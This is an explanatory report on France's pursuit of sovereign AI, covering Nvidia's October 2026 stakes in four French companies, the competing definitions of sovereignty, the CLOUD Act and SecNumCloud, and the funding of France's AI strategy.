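# France's own path in AI and Nvidia's part in it

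## What Nvidia and France announced in October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, announced in Paris that the company would take minority stakes, too small to give it control, in four French companies. He finished the visit at the Élysée Palace with President Emmanuel Macron. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of the processors on which developers train and run most AI models. France wants AI whose infrastructure, data and models it can control. This aim is called sovereign AI, though people disagree about what the term requires. Macron presented the announcements as a step towards it, but they also bring French companies closer to a foreign supplier. This raises the question of whether a country can be independent in AI while it relies on one American company.

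Doctolib runs a platform where patients book medical appointments, which has 50 million users. Genesis AI is a Franco-American start-up that develops AI for robots. Pigment sells AI-assisted planning software to businesses, and Entalpic uses generative AI to look for new materials for the chemical industry. Nvidia did not disclose how much it would pay for any of the four stakes, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d'IA* (2026).

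According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*, Huang said in Paris that Europe "needs to get in the race". He rejected calls to slow AI down and maintained that companies could develop the technology safely. He also argued that open-source models could help Europe narrow the gap with the United States, because they can cost less to use and users can adapt them more easily to local languages and needs. Nine days later, in Noovo Info's *Dangers de l'IA* (2026), he called for a "responsible optimism" and dismissed talk of the end of human civilisation as an invention.

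Macron used some of the same words to link the deals to French sovereignty. On the social network X, he welcomed Nvidia's investments and its promise to support a Franco-German initiative for open research. He said France and Nvidia shared the same demand for an AI that is open, safe and "in the service of our sovereignty". In a longer version of the post, translated in the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *马克龙会见黄仁勋，英伟达将投资四家法国初创公司* (2026), Macron called the day a new milestone. He said cooperation with Nvidia had been speeding up since the Choose France summit (the government's annual gathering for foreign investors) and now covered start-ups, large industrial groups, computing infrastructure and research. Nvidia's own post about the meeting, as quoted by Lecourrier.vn, listed open source, AI safety and its investments in France, but did not use the word sovereignty. That may mean little, since Huang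 promotes sovereign AI everywhere he goes, but the claim that these deals serve French sovereignty came from the president.

In *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026), the European broadcaster Euronews said in its headline that France "carves its own path with Nvidia's help", and its summary line mentioned Nvidia's bet of almost $10 billion in Europe alongside the French push for AI sovereignty. The Spanish edition's *Nvidia refuerza su apuesta por Francia en plena carrera de la IA* (2026) went further, and also carried a headline about Europe's great bet on not depending on China and the United States. That is odd if taken literally, because Nvidia is an American company. A week later, the Axios reporter Basu (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tour in *Nvidia's global power play*, writing that countries racing to secure their independence in AI may end up more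 reliant than ever on one American firm.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia designs the chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side, while the central processor of an ordinary computer has a modest number of powerful cores that work through long chains of varied instructions.

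Neural networks, the technique behind current AI, need this kind of processing. To a computer, a neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables. Almost all of its work is multiplying those tables by the numbers that represent the input. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands of units can share them. The industry calls the processing capacity available for this work "compute".

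Compute is used both to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters. For a language model, the developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, and compares the prediction with the actual word. Software then calculates which direction each parameter should move to reduce the error and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. This process repeats over trillions of words. Running a model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the parameters. The model takes in a question and computes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one.

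A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, and running it takes two per parameter for every token it handles. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations to train. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 190 years. Ten thousand of them working together would take about a week, or somewhat longer in practice because machines break down and wait for one another. A 500-token answer needs only about 10¹⁴ operations, which one GPU could do in a tenth of a second. But a developer trains a given model only once, and at a billion such answers a day, the operations spent on answering would overtake those spent on training after sixty days.

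A country therefore needs GPUs even if it doesn't train its own models. A French hospital or ministry can use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and avoid the 6 × 10²⁴ operations of training. But every answer still requires computation on a machine that someone has to own and house.

That somewhere is usually a data centre, a building that supplies large numbers of computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. One reason is memory. At two bytes per parameter, the invented model takes up 200 gigabytes, roughly all the memory of a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU, and training needs several times as much again for intermediate results. Operators therefore split a large model across many GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly over very fast links and do this best when they are close together. Inference is easier to spread over smaller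 sites, but a service with millions of users still fills rows of racks, which are cheaper to power and cool in one place.

Electricity supply often limits the size of data centres, so the industry tends to measure them in megawatts rather than chips. Nvidia reports that Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of AI models, is building a 44-megawatt centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Nvidia calls large data centres like this "AI factories". It sells much of what goes into them: the GPUs, the central processors that feed them, the networking equipment that connects them, and CUDA, the software platform programmers use to write code for its GPUs. So when Huang takes a stake in a company that will use a lot of AI, he is also investing in a likely customer, or in a customer of a customer.

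### The tour and the totals

Huang's European tour began in Paris and went on to London, Stockholm and Berlin. In Paris he joked that he was "the biggest VC in Europe" (a VC, or venture capitalist, invests in young companies). The French economy minister compared the AI revolution to the Gold Rush. In London Huang announced stakes in five British start-ups, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026) reports that Nvidia also donated computing capacity to Britain. In Sweden he unveiled a supercomputer that leading Swedish industrialists had backed. In Germany he pressed Chancellor Friedrich Merz to loosen regulation, and on 21 October he opened Nvidia's conference in Berlin.

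Basu offers a commercial explanation for this travel. Some of Nvidia's big customers are "neoclouds", companies that borrow heavily to buy GPUs and rent them out, and their shares and bonds had just plunged. Governments that want their own data centres would be a new class of buyer, less exposed to investor sentiment. France fits that description well, and Huang had reasons to court it that were unrelated to the merits of Doctolib or Entalpic.

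In Paris he told journalists that Nvidia had already invested at least $8 billion in Europe and would add $2 billion, but reports disagree about the dates. The French agency reported that Nvidia had invested the $8 billion in the previous year and expected to spend the $2 billion during the current one. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the $8 billion covered "the past year" and that the $2 billion consisted of deals Nvidia planned to announce within a week. 凤凰网 also gave the one-week timeframe.

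Later, in Berlin, Huang said that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year, according to an Austrian agency report carried by trend.at, *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026). He then said that it had announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the last week alone. The simplest reading is that the $10 billion combines the $8 billion and the planned $2 billion from Paris, with the latter now counted as invested. On that reading, the $10 billion should not be added to the $8 billion. Euronews supports this, as it was already writing of "almost $10 billion" on 14 October, a week before the Berlin speech. It remains an inference, because none of the reports breaks the sum down.

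Some editors made a different mistake and merged Huang's two Berlin sentences. According to the summary that accompanied trend.at's report, Nvidia was putting $10 billion into 14 start-ups. Huang's words do not support that claim, and it is implausible. The investments would average about $714 million each, when investors had valued the whole of Doctolib at €3.6 billion that spring. If the 14 stakes account for the $2 billion instead, the average is about $143 million, which seems more plausible for minority stakes in young companies. But nobody has confirmed that the $2 billion paid for those 14 stakes.

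Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA* described the French stakes as part of a $10 billion European strategy. That fairly describes Nvidia's intentions but doesn't show the French share of the $2 billion, which could be large or very small. If Huang's count of fourteen companies included the four French and five British start-ups, the other five were elsewhere. Nvidia's German holdings include the robot makers Agile Robots and Neura Robotics, the AI developer Black Forest Labs and the satellite maker Reflex Aerospace, though the agency did not specify which of these stakes were new.

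In September Nvidia had announced that it would take control of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, for $12.9 billion. That is more than the total Huang claimed for Europe, so his figures cannot include all of it. Perhaps Nvidia counted the purchase as American, or left it out because it had not yet paid.

It is unclear whether Huang's totals cover only shares or also include gifts, such as the British one, or the guarantees Nvidia gives on behalf of other firms. It is also unclear how much of the money has been paid. An investment commitment is a publicly announced intention to invest, which is different from money spent or a data centre in operation. In Paris, the $2 billion was plainly a commitment. Eight days later in Berlin, Huang used the past tense for the whole amount, but it seems unlikely that every deal had closed in between.

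Even at face value, $10 billion is modest beside the hundreds of billions that Huang has pledged around the world. But a small fraction of it can determine how a start-up fares over the next few years.

### Chronology, June 2025 to December 2026

The October visit followed sixteen months of announcements, and two later events have changed how it looks.

- 11 June 2025: Nvidia holds a conference in Paris, at the VivaTech trade fair. NVIDIA (2025) announces that it is working with European nations and companies to build infrastructure on its Blackwell chips, with the French operator Orange among the telecoms partners. Huang promises ten times as much AI computing capacity in Europe within two years and a multi-billion-dollar partnership with Mistral, which Macron calls "historic" in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025). Macron also describes the building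 of AI infrastructure as "our fight for sovereignty", according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia's AI projects highlight Europe's lack of AI infrastructure* (2025).
- 2026, before the October visit: the Choose France summit brings further investment commitments.
- 2026: NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first deployment, which the two companies had announced in June 2025, is running on 18,000 of its GB200 systems. This part of the Paris promises has therefore become working machinery.
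- September 2026: Nvidia announces the purchase of Hugging Face.
- 13 October 2026: Huang announces the four French stakes and meets Macron.
- 21 October 2026: Huang speaks in Berlin of nearly $10 billion and 14 stakes. Nvidia also presents a "sovereign" package there that combines its chips with a new family of open-weight models.
- 12 November 2026: Huang resigns with immediate effect. NVIDIA appoints its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and gives no reason for his departure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, connects it with two weeks of press reports about his relationships with two women. According to the New York Times, US intelligence believed that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited one of them to spy on him.
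- 1 December 2026: Macron tells the news outlet Politico that Europe is "very, very" dependent on Nvidia.

Huang had made the European promises in person, and he left Nvidia a month after the Paris visit. The board said it expects customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption, but it did not mention the European investments. It is unclear whether his successor will want to be the biggest venture capitalist in Europe.

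In October, Macron praised Nvidia as a partner in sovereignty. Seven weeks later, in a December interview reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (2026), he said that anyone who builds data centres today needs Nvidia. He added that other companies supply comparable equipment and that Europe is beginning to buy from them, but said he wants to "de-risk" the model by adding more suppliers. He saw no security risk for France in Nvidia itself. A government can welcome a supplier's money while it looks for a second supplier, but in December Macron described as a risk the same reliance that the October deals had extended.

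## What "sovereign AI" means

Huang told an AI conference in Paris in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI", long before Macron praised Nvidia's investments in the name of French sovereignty. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed what companies now sell as sovereign AI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They call Nvidia and its chief executive a primary driver of the term and a primary beneficiary, since press estimates put sovereign AI at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue.

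Governments and researchers use the term in other senses, and a country can be sovereign in one of them and dependent in another.

### The definitions in use

*What Is Sovereign AI?*, an article by Lee on Nvidia's blog, defines the term as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Her French example was Scaleway, a cloud company in the iliad telecoms group, which was building a supercomputer out of 1,016 Nvidia GPUs. "Its own" therefore includes machines that a French company has bought from abroad. Under this definition, buying from Nvidia makes a country more sovereign, so Macron's thanks make sense.

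The French government agreed with Germany on a definition that covers digital technology in general. The *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (17 June 2026) defines digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies". Those technologies include hardware, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique*. The aim is for the EU, states, and public and private bodies to be able to act independently and keep the final say over their own activities. *France, Germany propose six-pillar framework for assessing EU digital sovereignty* (Tar and Newman, 2026) lists the criteria: legal control, technological capabilities, economic value creation, data protection, interoperability and the resilience of infrastructure.

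The two governments added that Europe should reduce its dependencies while cooperating with trusted foreign partners that meet its sovereignty requirements. Le Monde Informatique read this as a concession to Germany, which had recently agreed to a €7.8 billion Amazon cloud, isolated from the rest of Amazon's network. The clause could also cover Nvidia, if Paris and Berlin decide to trust it. The French state applied a simpler test in the same week when it barred officials from tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model, as Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*.

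The European Union's main bill on sovereign AI, the Cloud and AI Development Act, does not define the term. The European Commission proposed the bill on 3 June 2026. One of its general objectives is to increase Europe's "resilience and strategic autonomy in cloud and AI technologies", according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The 129-page proposal uses the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" 72 times, but Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* found no explanation of either.

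The nearest thing to a definition is the set of tests that cloud providers would have to pass to sell to public bodies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm Covington, sets out four levels:

- Level 1: the provider keeps its infrastructure and its customers' data in the EU.
- Level 2: the staff who run the service are in the EU as well, and a foreign-controlled provider must shield its customers from foreign demands for data and from foreign sanctions.
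- Level 3: Europeans own and control the provider, unless the Commission has formally recognised the owner's home country. One condition is that the country cannot force a provider to disrupt its service.
- Level 4: the exception for recognised countries disappears, and nobody outside the EU may control the design or maintenance of the software.

None of these tests concerns who made the chips. European hardware counts only in public tenders, where it is one of several factors that together would earn a bidder perhaps 15 points out of 120. A French cloud running on Nvidia GPUs could therefore reach level 3. It might fail level 4 because Nvidia controls the CUDA software, depending on how regulators interpret the rule. In Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026), two researchers from the AI Now Institute make the more basic objection that the EU treats cloud and AI as separate markets,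 although they consider sovereignty in AI impossible without sovereignty in the cloud.

Think tanks tend to define AI sovereignty in terms of decisions. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, defines it as a spectrum of strategies that help a country make its own decisions about AI, "rather than literal autarky". *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) divides the subject into data, compute, models and norms (the laws and safety rules that AI has to follow). *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adds that sovereignty in each of the four is a matter of degree.

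*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three levels of sovereignty: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside. The researchers looked at nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market and found that which countries have "compute sovereignty" changes with the level chosen. In their view, the level that matters most depends on a government's goals.

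### Six questions

Expanding the three questions from Hawkins and her colleagues to six clears up much of the disagreement. The six questions are where the machines are located, who owns and operates them, whose laws apply to the operator, who makes the chips, who trained the model, and who holds the data.

Location gives the host state some power, because its inspectors can enter the building and its courts can order the operator to act. Many countries lack even this power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) counted, 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment suited to training models. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats researchers' names for the resulting groups: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute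 South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" with nothing.

But a data centre in France can have a foreign operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports to study 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%. These figures are rough, because the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for about a third of the value. In the European cloud market, the share held by providers based in the EU fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022, by the European Commission's count.

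The operator matters because it can see what the machines are doing and decide who uses them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty largely in these terms, as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out without depending too heavily on outsiders. A state can also claim authority over its nationals abroad, including companies, so an American operator near Paris is subject to US law as well as French law.

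A chip supplier has a different kind of power over its customers. It controls their next order and the software that keeps the chips useful, but it does not normally store their data, and GPUs already installed keep working if deliveries stop. Tanner and colleagues rank France as a leader in AI models and say EU members hold leading positions in every layer of the technology except computing hardware.

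Who trained a model matters most when the customer only rents access to it. OpenAI's programme for governments, for example, offers versions of its models adapted to local languages, but Meinhardt and colleagues point out that customers can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. The developer can also withdraw the models. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep its copy even if the developer stops offering it, but still depends on others for a better one.

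Where data are stored is a separate matter from where the model comes from. A French hospital can keep its records on its own servers and send extracts to a foreign model, or it can put all its records in a foreign cloud and run a French model there. People might call either arrangement sovereign.

### The CLOUD Act and SecNumCloud

The best-known example of a foreign law that applies to data in European data centres is the CLOUD Act, or Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. Microsoft had been resisting a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The Act settled the dispute by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid warrant or order, wherever the data are stored.

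The Act is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers access to data in legal proceedings and doesn't give anyone the power to switch off a service, though Washington has other tools for that, such as sanctions and export controls. Encryption gives customers some protection. Microsoft offers European customers a cloud service in which they keep the encryption keys elsewhere, so Microsoft can't read the data it stores. This works better for storage than for AI, because a model normally has to work on readable data, and hiding that data from the operator during processing requires special hardware protection.

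Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an implicit admission that the technical controls do not remove the companies' exposure to US law. That seems right, since the companies would not need to promise to contest such orders if the controls made them impossible to enforce.

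France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a security qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services. Its rules set technical requirements and also aim to keep customers' data under European law alone. The 2022 version limits each shareholder from outside the EU to 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together to 39%, so an American cloud company can't qualify through a wholly owned subsidiary.

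However, it can license its technology to a French company. The defence group Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs on Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's. Both ventures sought the qualification. A French company operates the service and controls administrative access, so US authorities have no American operator from which to demand the data. Amazon instead owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives customers weaker legal protection.

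SecNumCloud covers the operator and the law that applies to it. Google and Microsoft still write the software that S3NS and Bleu depend on, and if they stopped sending updates, the French operators would have to keep running the versions they had. On a plain reading of the Commission's proposal, neither venture could easily reach level 4.

The CLOUD Act also helps explain why Nvidia can market itself as an ally of sovereignty more easily than Amazon and Microsoft can. Nvidia often sells its equipment to national telecoms operators, which run it and hold the data. If the operator is French and has no American parent, Nvidia's nationality gives US investigators no obvious way to get the files of the operator's customers. For a government that worries mainly about surveillance, Huang's offer is a real improvement on renting from an American cloud.

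### Self-sufficiency and choice

A self-sufficient country would produce everything it needs for AI at home. Tanner and colleagues call this "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because the supply chain has bottlenecks at every stage from minerals to talent. Even the United States relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer for most of Nvidia's chips. But a French ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers decides how to use the model, even though nobody in France could have built the processors. It has the final say that the Franco-German definition requires, at least until the servers need replacing.

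Having a choice of suppliers is different from both. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) compares the EU, which wants to keep foreign clouds away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts data centres for both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba. Malaysia can threaten to move from one to the other, but hosting both exposes infrastructure on its soil to the laws of two foreign powers.

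Being able to switch suppliers doesn't protect a customer from a risk that all the suppliers share. A French company that can switch between Amazon, Google and Microsoft has some defence against a price rise, but an order from Washington could stop all three. A ministry that relies on one French supplier stays within French law but has no alternative if the supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Macron said in December that he wanted more chip suppliers, which would give France more choice but would make it more sovereign only if some of them were outside American control.

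### Three French cases

The answers to the six questions are quite different for an American company's data centre in France, Mistral's own cloud, and Doctolib's plan to develop health assistants with Nvidia's help.

| Question | American cloud in France | Mistral's own cloud | Doctolib's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the machines stand? | France | Near Paris, for the Bruyères-le-Châtel site; the cloud has several sites | Undisclosed |
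| Who owns and operates them? | An American company | Mistral operates the cloud, though others may own some of the buildings | Undisclosed |
| Whose law reaches the operator? | French and EU law, plus US law, including the CLOUD Act | French and EU law; US law mainly through any business in the United States | French and EU law for Doctolib; US law too if it uses an American host |
| Who makes the chips? | Nvidia or the cloud company designs them | Nvidia designs them | Nvidia designs them |
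| Who trained the model? | The customer's choice, which may be French | Mistral | Doctolib, using Nvidia's open software |
| Who holds the data? | The American company, though customers may keep the encryption keys | Mistral and its customers | Doctolib, and any host it uses |

Only the location of the American cloud is certain to be French. Location is the easiest feature for companies to advertise, but it protects the customer least. Mistral does much better because it trains and runs its own models, and the main American element in its cloud is the Nvidia equipment.

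Doctolib is harder to judge. Its chief executive, Stanislas Niox-Château, said it would use Nvidia's chips, computing power and open software to obtain a sovereign AI, trained with "our models" and "our data" and "controlled by us", according to Lecourrier.vn. He was describing a company's independence from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is worth having, but he claimed control only of the model and the data. If Doctolib ran the system on an American cloud, the CLOUD Act could apply to its patients' records. With a French operator, its position would be close to Mistral's.

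In all three cases, an American company designed the chips. Whether that matters as much as the rest depends on what sovereignty is supposed to achieve.

### The argument for sovereign AI

The general case for sovereign AI rests on four premises: AI becomes essential, foreigners can withdraw or misuse the supply, domestic control reduces that risk, and the gain is worth the cost. Suppose that losing its AI would cost a ministry L euros, that the chance of this in any year is p, and that domestic control would prevent a share r of the damage. Paying C euros more each year for a domestic system makes sense if p × r × L is greater than C. With invented figures of a €400 million loss, a 5% yearly chance and half the damage prevented, the ministry should pay up to €10 million more a year. If p, r or L is close to zero, the case fails. The formula leaves out things that are hard to price, such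 as privacy and bargaining power.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes AI as "a foundational governing infrastructure" and warns that countries which fail to adopt it at scale may lose competitiveness and, eventually, some of their sovereignty. That warning also supports the best objection to insisting on French models. If slow adoption is the danger, France should use the best models available now, whoever makes them, because waiting for a French equivalent could do more harm than depending on an American one. The reply is that heavy use makes a loss of supply so damaging. A hospital that has reorganised its admissions and records around a model can't quickly go back. The EU used a similar example when it presented its June proposals, saying that Europe cannot depend on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals running and its energy grids stable,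 according to ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence*.

Until this summer, the risk that supply could stop was mostly hypothetical for users of American models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* adds that its other models stayed available and that the company believed the order was a misunderstanding. The government had not published the order's text when lawyers examined the case in Just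 Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A week after the order, Macron called on Europeans to prefer European technology.

A sceptic can fairly reply that this was one order about two models, that Americans lost access too, and that it was not aimed at France. In *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the commentator consensusdrift suspects the department's main goal may have been to take the models offline. The US government also wants to sell American AI abroad. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has offered other countries American technology for sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control".

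But none of this would have helped a French company using Fable 5 that Friday. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, so a supplier's goodwill offers little protection. consensusdrift notes that Kratsios's offer includes no assurance that the United States will keep the technology available. Suppliers also pull out for their own reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain, which had been part of the British government's plans for sovereign AI. These cases aren't enough to estimate p, but they show that it isn't negligible.

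Domestic control may reduce the risk less than its supporters expect. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a "fundamental paradox": companies promise countries ownership of their AI while deepening their dependence on American technology. A government that buys Nvidia's chips, software and models as one package may own every machine and still find it very expensive to switch suppliers. Domestic systems can also be less secure or reliable than foreign ones, and Tanner and colleagues warn that an authoritarian government could use them against its own citizens.

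The best reply is that running a model locally gives a country time. A customer can lose access to a model rented over the internet in an afternoon, but a model whose parameters are on French-operated machines in France keeps running after a quarrel with the supplier, probably for years. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* bases its proposal on having this time in reserve. It recommends a "deliberately minimal degree" of control over hardware, above all shared computing capacity, so that a country can reverse its dependence without making everything itself. This is convincing for hospitals and ministries that need to keep a service running, but less so for a developer like Mistral, which needs new chips to train its next model.

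Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap. He argued that countries which try to own their compute, data and models will build undersized copies of last year's breakthroughs and fall a generation behind. Huang has taken the opposite view. According to NVIDIA, he told a 2024 summit in Dubai that building national AI infrastructure was "not that costly" and "not that hard". But the first step he proposed was to put a country's language and culture into its own language model, which is far easier than keeping up with the most advanced models. Both men had something to sell. Tanner and colleagues share some of Helberg's concern and warn of expensive facilities that stand half empty. They disclose that their institutions' donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell the foreign alternative, and say that this did not influence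 their findings.

Helberg's objection is strong against a country that wants to own everything, which the Franco-German definition doesn't require. A government can cost each part of the system separately. Running an open-weight model on a French operator's machines costs a hospital relatively little and protects it from a same-day cut-off and most of the reach of the CLOUD Act. Creating a French rival to Nvidia would cost vastly more and guard against a danger that would develop more slowly. A government could reasonably fund the hospital's system but not the chip maker, as long as it expects to keep buying chips.

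## France's AI programme and what sets it apart

The French state has spent most of its own AI money on research and training, and has left the big data centres to private investors, most of them foreign. By mid-2025 it had committed about €2.1 billion to its national AI strategy over seven years. The better-known figure of €109 billion, which Macron announced at a summit, is private investment that the state does not control.

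### The national strategy

Macron launched France's AI strategy in March 2018, after the mathematician Cédric Villani led a study of AI for the government. Macron promised to act on research, open data, the industries that AI would change most, and ethics. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national auditors, is the fullest account of what followed.

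The first phase ran from 2018 to 2022. The state planned to spend €1.5 billion and committed just under €1.3 billion. Nearly half went to research and €366 million to defence and security, but none of the €128 million planned for university courses below doctoral level was committed. These figures are approximate because the ministries had not kept proper track of their spending and struggled to reconstruct it for the auditors.

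France 2030, the state's general investment plan for industry and technology, paid for the second phase of the AI programme, from 2023 to 2025. The government had announced this phase a year before ChatGPT came out, and then had to add generative AI, where France seemed to depend almost completely on foreign technology. It also cut the budget from €1.5 billion to €1.055 billion. Of the reduced budget, 65% went to research and training, 13% to generative AI, and only 1% to helping companies adopt AI.

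By 30 June 2025, the government had set aside €1,055 million for the programme's second phase (the programmed budget), formally promised €830 million of that to recipients (commitments) and paid out €289 million of the promised money (payments). Officials can quote any of these figures for the same programme. Each is part of the one before it, so adding them together would count some of the money more than once.

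The state had committed all €360 million for the AI Clusters, nine university centres for research and teaching, but had paid out only €61 million. Multi-year grants are always paid out slowly, so this gap isn't in itself a sign of waste. But the first commitments came three years after the announcement, and the Cour des comptes blames the low rate of payment on late starts like this one. Any decision above €15 million needs the prime minister's approval, which takes months, and the official who coordinates the whole strategy has essentially one deputy as staff.

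The government's press kit for the February 2025 summit, Business France's *Make France an AI powerhouse* (2025), states that more than €2.5 billion "has been invested" since 2018. That appears to be the sum of the planned budgets, €1.5 billion for the first phase and about €1 billion for the second. Another official estimate puts commitments to AI across France 2030 at €3.4 billion by the end of 2024, but it covers far more than the AI strategy, and the two figures cannot be added together.

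Macron announced a third phase of the strategy in February 2025. The auditors list €100 million for ambitious industrial projects, €100 million for French cloud providers, €70 million for computing capacity, €40 million for research posts and €25 million for chips and related software. Earlier plans had already included €210 million of this €335 million. In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised an additional €655 million from France 2030 for computing, research and companies, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). That is more than the state committed in two average years of the strategy. How much the money achieves will depend on whether the state pays it out faster than before.

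The strategy has had some successes. France had one developer of generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten soon afterwards. The number of AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The Cour des comptes concludes that France can stand comparison with any competitor except the United States and China. It is hard to tell how much of this the strategy caused, because the government launched the second and third phases without thoroughly evaluating what came before.

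### The €109 billion

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France "over the coming years". The Cour des comptes describes it as private money, essentially for data centres. Such commitments are more clearly called pledges, because they are much weaker than the state's budget commitments.

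Stargardter, writing for the news agency Reuters, listed the main ones at the time:

| Investor | Home country | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | UAE | €30–50 billion | An AI campus of up to one gigawatt |
| Brookfield | Canada | €20 billion | AI projects |
| Fluidstack | Britain | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer |
| Digital Realty | United States | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
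| Apollo | United States | $5 billion (€4.8 billion) | Energy for AI |
| Amazon | United States | €1.2 billion | Part of a €6 billion cloud plan |
| Equinix | United States | €0.6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
| Mistral | France | No figure | A supercomputer |

The foreign pledges in the table total €73 billion to €93 billion, depending on the Emirati figure. If Macron's €109 billion total counts them in full, at least two-thirds of it is foreign, and perhaps 85% or more, which leaves at most a third for French companies' pledges.

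The €109 billion is not entirely private. The largest investor is a foreign state, acting through the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. The French state is also involved through its public investment bank, Bpifrance, which is a partner in the Emirati campus along with Mistral and Nvidia. The auditors do not give Bpifrance's share, so the amount of French public money in the total is uncertain, though probably small.

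The pledges also differ in how binding they are. The Emirati figure was an estimate of what a campus with a capacity of up to a gigawatt would cost. The French presidency said this capacity "represents investments of 30 to 50 billion euros" (Fortune, 2025). Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding, which normally records an intention without obliging anyone to build. Amazon had already pledged its €1.2 billion at another summit nine months earlier.

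In January 2026 the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, said that data centre projects were "gradually" taking shape (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, 2026). Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money* cites a La Tribune report that the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion pledged within ten months. A secured project might have a site, a signed contract or a bank loan, which are very different stages. Neither source gives an amount spent. Builders were at work on the first Emirati campus by June 2026, and Mistral's machines near Paris are running, but this does not show that France has received close to €90 billion.

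### Choose France

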